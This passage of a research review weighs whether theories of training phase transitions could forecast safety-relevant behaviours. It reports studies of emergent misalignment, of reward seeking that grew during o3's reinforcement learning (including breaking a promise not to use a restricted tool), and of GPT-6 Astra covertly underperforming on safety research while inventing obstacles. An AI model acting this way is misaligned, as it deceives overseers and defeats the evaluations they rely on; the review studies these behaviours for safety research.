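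As the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated pattern separated from other tokens in a map of the susceptibilities. The maps look similar across four seeds. Wang and colleagues also found a previously unknown structure for predicting spaces and line breaks, so the method can reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for. But they drew the maps at only four checkpoints (steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900), which they chose based on the stages already identified. The circuit formed between the first and third checkpoints, so the maps can't show whether susceptibilities changed before it formed.

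The evidence on negative curvature is similar. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text of fixed width. The network suddenly learned to count characters, and a direction of negative curvature appeared temporarily during the change. Chaudhari describes this curvature as a sign that the network was escaping from a saddle, not as a precursor. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet fully established how such escapes relate to the specialization of attention heads in realistic transformers.

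*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports an early signal in a network that learns from unlabeled images. The signal compares a quantity calculated from the network's hidden states with a critical value. When the researchers altered the training procedure, the signal diverged from that of a normal run about eight epochs before the network's accuracy at grouping images did. However, they chose the thresholds afterwards and ran only one seed per condition. Early divergence preceded an improvement in one case and a decline in another, so it indicated that a change was coming but not its direction.

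### Variation between seeds

Catteau and colleagues propose locating transitions by the variation between seeds. This would provide a warning only if the variation grew while the average score was still flat. Fluctuations grow this way before a second-order transition. In the example with a m² + m⁴, the typical deviation of m more than doubles as a falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the average of m stays at zero.

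Variation between runs also grows if each run either forms the heads or doesn't, but then it rises together with the average score. If a share q of runs has the heads, and a run scores 1 with them and 0 without, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). This is zero when no run has the heads, 0.30 when one in ten does, and 0.50 when half do. The only warning is then that some runs form the heads with less data than others, and seeing this requires training many networks at each dataset size.

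## Could the theory forecast safety-relevant capabilities before they appear?

Safety researchers want to know when a model will become able to do something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems, or when it will start to pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Induction heads are not dangerous in themselves, so forecasting them is mainly practice for forecasting these changes. The forecasts in earlier sections suggest six requirements for forecasting a mechanism, and induction heads meet most of them.

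1. Someone has named the mechanism in advance. Researchers had already described induction heads when they began to predict their dates.
2. There is a measure of how far the mechanism has formed, such as the prefix-matching score.
3. The forecaster knows which property of the data drives it. For induction heads, this is how often and how reliably the text repeats itself.
4. A few numbers describe the process. Three are enough in Muşat and colleagues' solvable model, but nobody has derived such a reduction for a full language model.
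5. The forecaster fixes all constants before the test, as Dong did with the ratio between the dates of copying and induction heads.
6. The date varies little between runs. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, seeds typically differed by about 10%.

Dong also fixed the factors of the rate law for circuits in advance, then made predictions for new combinations of settings with errors of 1–8%. But the work covers only circuits that need all their parts, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The behaviors that worry safety researchers are harder to fit into this scheme, as three recent cases show.

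### Misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misaligned much more broadly. A model trained to give bad medical advice may also give malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In one version, they trained only a tiny addition to the network called a rank-one adapter. It adds b(a · x) to the output of a layer with input x, where a and b are trainable vectors. The vector a determines which inputs activate the adapter, and b determines what it adds.

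The direction of b turned sharply within a short period of training. When the team amplified the adapter at successive checkpoints, the share of misaligned answers also rose sharply at around that point. The overlap between the current b and its final direction could therefore serve as an order parameter. But the final direction is known only after training, the same problem Nanda and colleagues had with the frequencies of the modular-addition circuit. A forecaster would have to take the direction from an earlier run and hope that the new run ends up with the same one.

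Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, propose order parameters that don't require looking inside the network. They describe aspects of the answers in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy they are, and have a language model score each one. They also measure how much the whole distribution of answers changes during fine-tuning and calculate how much of that change each aspect accounts for. This guards against tracking a single score and missing other changes.

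Arnold and Lörch found that behavior changed after the size of the gradient peaked. The peak could therefore be an early sign, though it would show only that something was changing, not what. Neither paper predicted when the transition would happen, since both located it in runs that had already finished.

Even so, this is the most promising of the three cases for a real test. The training set is fixed, as in most of the solvable models, and the runs are short enough to repeat with many seeds. Researchers could use small models to measure how the time of emergence depends on the learning rate and the dataset. They could then use the resulting formula, without adjusting it further, to publish a forecast for a larger model before training it.

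### Reward seeking grows during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader is usually automated. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The second disposition is called reward seeking.

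Reward seeking is different from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. This model seeks reward without hacking, and its behavior looks exactly as intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward seeking by changing what models believe about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers a feature f, such as a certain coding style, while the developer prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines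 the measure as

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the developer. The reversal matters because reading about a coding style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who prefers it.

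The team applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
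|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's style preferences also trended upward, more strongly in some than in others. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. To validate the measure, the team trained three models to favor a known party. On short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gap for the party it had been trained to favor.

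Reading the model's reasoning would have been a less reliable test. In evaluations designed to elicit reward seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but chose the action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The grader gap meets the requirement for a measure, and researchers can track it during training. Højmark and colleagues forecast that reward seeking will grow as developers use more RL, but they don't use the gap to predict when or by how much. Their forecast may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it means that knowing a model has undergone RL isn't enough to predict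 that it will seek reward.

### An equation for how traits spread

To predict which traits will become more common, a theory has to connect them to the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

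A related equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe evolution, shows how this kind of accounting works. Suppose an update changes the probability of a response from p to p′, and let s be 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of responses with the trait then changes by

Cov(p′/p, s)

The covariance is taken over responses from the model before the update. It is positive if responses with the trait gained more probability, on average, than those without it.

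A trait can become more common during training without being rewarded itself, if it tends to occur alongside one that is. Suppose that half of a model's responses are careful, and that 60% of the careful responses and 20% of the careless ones express doubts about the task. Doubts then appear in 40% of all responses. If training rewards only carefulness, and every response becomes careful, that share rises to 60%.

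*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on an artificial problem of this type, where a trait is correlated with quality but only quality earns reward. The equation closely tracked the trait's rate under different correlations and initial rates. A trait that appeared in no responses could not spread, however strongly it would have been correlated with reward.

The Price equation tracks a trait exactly through any update, but only because someone measures the covariance again each time. The equations in earlier sections are closed, meaning that they also determine how each of their terms changes. Forecasting a trait from its initial rate of change requires extra assumptions that close the Price equation too.

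For a simple version, let q be the trait's rate and D the extra reward that responses with the trait earn on average, and assume that D stays constant. If each update raises the trait's log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by the same amount ηD, then

dq/dt = ηD q(1 − q)

This is the same S-shaped growth as in Nam and colleagues' model of skill learning. If training instead follows the plain gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds, the equation becomes

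dq/dt = ηD q²(1 − q)²

The additional factor q(1 − q) appears because a rare trait occurs in few of the model's responses and so contributes little to the gradient. The table shows how long the trait takes to reach half of all responses for ηD = 0.01.

| Initial rate of the trait | Steps if log-odds rise steadily | Steps with the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 1,330 |
| 1% | 460 | 10,800 |
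| 0.01% | 920 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | never | never |

So the same trait could take over within a thousand steps or go unnoticed for a million, depending on the update rule. The experiment on hitchhiking traits used GRPO, a common RL method that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average. GRPO doesn't exactly follow either of the two simple update rules.

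The initial rate is also hard to measure when it matters most. If one response in a million shows the trait and each update uses 1,000 responses, the first example appears after 1,000 updates on average. But it appears within about 105 updates in 10% of runs and takes more than 2,300 in another 10%, so two runs with the same setup could acquire the trait at very different times. A real network also uses the same weights for all its responses, so reinforcing some of them can raise the rate of a trait before any response has shown it.

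### Why varied training could favor reward seeking

The same equations suggest why the variety of training environments matters. Suppose a model trains on n environments, such as different kinds of programming task, with an equal share of the updates from each. It can succeed in an environment either by learning a local skill, which helps only there, or by reasoning about what the grader rewards, which helps everywhere. Each local skill benefits from only 1/n of the updates, while the general strategy benefits from all of them. Once the model earns the reward in an environment using one approach, it gains little there from learning the other.

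Suppose each local skill starts at a rate of 1% and reward seeking at 0.01%. With the plain gradient and 10 environments, the local skills take about 108,000 steps to learn and reward seeking takes a million. With 100 environments, the local skills take 1.08 million steps, and reward seeking is learned slightly sooner. The total number of updates is the same in both cases. For rare strategies, reward seeking is learned first if its initial rate is more than about 1/n of a local skill's, where n is the number of environments. This boundary is a straight line on log-log axes. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about a toy model of this competition, also reports a nearly straight boundary.

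If the log-odds rise steadily, however, the boundary is at about 2 environments instead of 93, so the direction of the prediction is more trustworthy than any particular threshold. The calculation also assumes that reward seeking carries over fully from one environment to the next and earns as much reward as the local skills. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well but isn't reward seeking. Varied training might therefore favor the general reasoning skills that developers want. The theory explains why a general strategy wins, but which one wins depends on what the model could already do before RL.

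*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies this dependence and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. With the plain gradient, if two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one appears in more responses, gets more reinforcement, and becomes more common still. A forecaster would therefore have to measure how common competing strategies are before RL starts. Developers can do this for strategies they have thought of, if they aren't too rare.

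### When a model generates its own training data

Most of the calculations in earlier sections assume a fixed data distribution. But in RL, the model trains on responses it generates. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how each update changes the situations and rewards the model encounters next.

When a model trains on its own responses, the assumption of a fixed dataset fails in two ways. First, the experimenter no longer sets the number of useful examples. A million responses might contain 10,000 examples of a strategy or none, depending on what the model has already learned. Second, the examples depend on the weights, so one can't average over the data before studying the weights, as the replica method does. The information exponent fails in interactive learning for the same reason.

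Theory can still apply to RL because, if the prompts and the grader stay fixed, the expected reward is a fixed function of the weights, even though the responses change. *RL Perceptron*, by Patel, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025), derives closed equations for policy learning in a simple network that makes a series of decisions. The equations capture long delays in learning when rewards are rare. But the network's decisions don't affect which inputs it receives next, so the model leaves out the part of the feedback that matters most for an agent.

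*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) derives learning equations for another simple policy. Sparse rewards can slow learning exponentially, but variation in the input features can prevent this. As the weights on these features change, the policy reaches the reward more often, much as it would if a teacher had started with easier goals. The analysis of this case assumes that the features vary equally in all directions, and so strongly that the policy's other parameters hardly move while these weights change.

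*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends singular learning theory to RL by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity, rose. This supports the predicted order, but knowing the order of stages isn't enough to predict when each will begin. The grid world also has nothing like a grader that a policy could reason about.

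### A behavior that nobody had named

The third case fails the first requirement. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

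Staff first noticed the behavior when the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. Before that, nobody had a reason to compare the two presentations, so there was no order parameter to calculate. Researchers can now repeat the comparison on checkpoints of later models and measure how quickly the gap grows.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The Price equation allows for at least two explanations. Training might have rewarded the doubts themselves, or the doubts might have been correlated with something else that earned more reward, as in the example with careful responses. Measuring the covariance during training could help distinguish these explanations, but only if OpenAI had recorded how often doubts appeared and how those responses scored. If the first explanation is correct, changing the grader should remove the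 doubts, whereas under the second they could persist as long as training continued to reward the feature they were correlated with.

### Forecasting without a theory of the mechanism

The simplest way to forecast a capability without a solvable model is to measure a task score in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results and found that scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Scores measured before an abrupt change may all be near chance, so a trend fitted to them contains little information about the change.

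Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, try to solve that problem by making the ability appear early. Small models that fail a task completely when prompted can often do it after fine-tuning on examples of it. The researchers fine-tune models on different amounts of data, measure how far this shifts the point of emergence, and fit a curve to estimate where that point would be without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, this method sometimes correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

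This method could work for some dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer could fine-tune a small model on hacking tasks. It is much less suited to dispositions, because fine-tuning a model to seek reward shows that it can, but not whether ordinary training would teach it to. The method also requires examples of the behavior, so it would not have helped with covert underperformance before anyone suspected it.

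A third approach is to extrapolate the weights. Yuchen's *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the most important part of the weight changes in RL evolves linearly. In experiments with 13 language models and 10 algorithms, extrapolating this part from early training sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. A developer could use this to approximate the later model and test it for reward seeking before continuing the run.

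That would turn a forecasting problem into an ordinary evaluation, with no need for an order parameter. However, a trait can spread suddenly even if the weights change steadily. In the table's example, where the log-odds rise steadily from an initial rate of 0.01%, only 1% of responses show the trait halfway through the 920 steps. A small error in the extrapolated weights could then greatly change the predicted rate. Good reasoning performance doesn't show that the approximation is accurate enough for this purpose.

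### What safety frameworks rely on now

Under most major developers' safety frameworks, developers set capability thresholds, test models against them, and must strengthen safeguards once a model crosses a threshold or comes close. Dong describes this as developers who "poll evaluations and react". To allow for capability growth between tests, the frameworks include safety margins and rules about when to test again. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for example, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, among other triggers. Such a rule relies on an implicit forecast that no dangerous capability will go from undetectable to fully developed within that interval.

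The solvable models give reasons to doubt that a fourfold interval is short enough. In Nam and colleagues' model, a skill goes from 10% to 90% of its full strength while training time less than doubles. In Lavie and colleagues' calculation, the best solution for softmax attention jumps to copying while the training set grows by only 20%. Neither result applies directly to a dangerous capability, which probably requires many skills and may therefore develop more smoothly. But they show that a single mechanism can emerge entirely within a fourfold interval. Lavie and colleagues are similarly concerned that models might move into a higher risk class before anyone can prepare.

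Testing more often is one response that requires no theory. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward seeking during training, not only after deployment. This would at least reveal changes sooner, though each check uses compute and covers only the traits it was designed for.

### Is the theory worth the investment?

The best argument for the theory is that tests can measure only models that already exist. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research writes that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It gives this as its reason for shifting from evaluations to a "Science of Scheming", which studies whether and how future models will covertly pursue their own goals. Reward seeking makes the problem worse, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects a grader to check can pass the tests that developers use to detect misalignment. Barez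 and colleagues similarly argue for studying internal mechanisms because behavioral safety measures aren't robust to deceptive models, but they leave open whether current interpretability methods are good enough.

Theory could also be useful well before it can predict when a capability will appear. The equations for trait growth imply that developers should record each trait's initial rate and its correlation with reward, before and during RL. To test whether a variety of environments favors reward seeking, a developer could train copies of a small model on 10 and 100 environments with the same total compute. The theory of phase transitions can suggest when to expect a warning and when to rely on frequent tests instead. This research costs little compared with training a frontier model, and even a wrong prediction would be informative.

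The first argument against using the theory this way is that every successful forecast so far concerns a mechanism that researchers had already found and analyzed in a trained model. A new danger would have to be forecast before anyone had found its mechanism. The constants are also unlikely to transfer, since even for the induction head, the best-studied mechanism, context length has opposite effects in a solvable model and in language models. For RL, the Price equation still needs measurements at every step, and the assumptions that turn it into a forecast can change the predicted time of emergence by a factor of a thousand. Money spent on testing checkpoints more often would provide information about the actual model.

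Another objection is that a reliable theory of emergence would also help developers build capabilities faster. Dong presents the rate law partly as a way to choose training data that will produce a desired capability, and to predict when it becomes too late for a model to learn it. A developer could use the same knowledge to delay a dangerous capability, but the commercial incentive to speed up useful ones is stronger.

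The current evidence is too weak to justify relaxing a safeguard based on a solvable model's prediction that a capability is still far off. A modest research program is easier to defend, especially if it publishes its forecasts before the training runs begin. Emergent misalignment is a suitable first target because the runs are short and a measure already exists. A forecast should beat a simple baseline, such as the average time of emergence in earlier runs, and be tested on enough seeds to show how often it fails.
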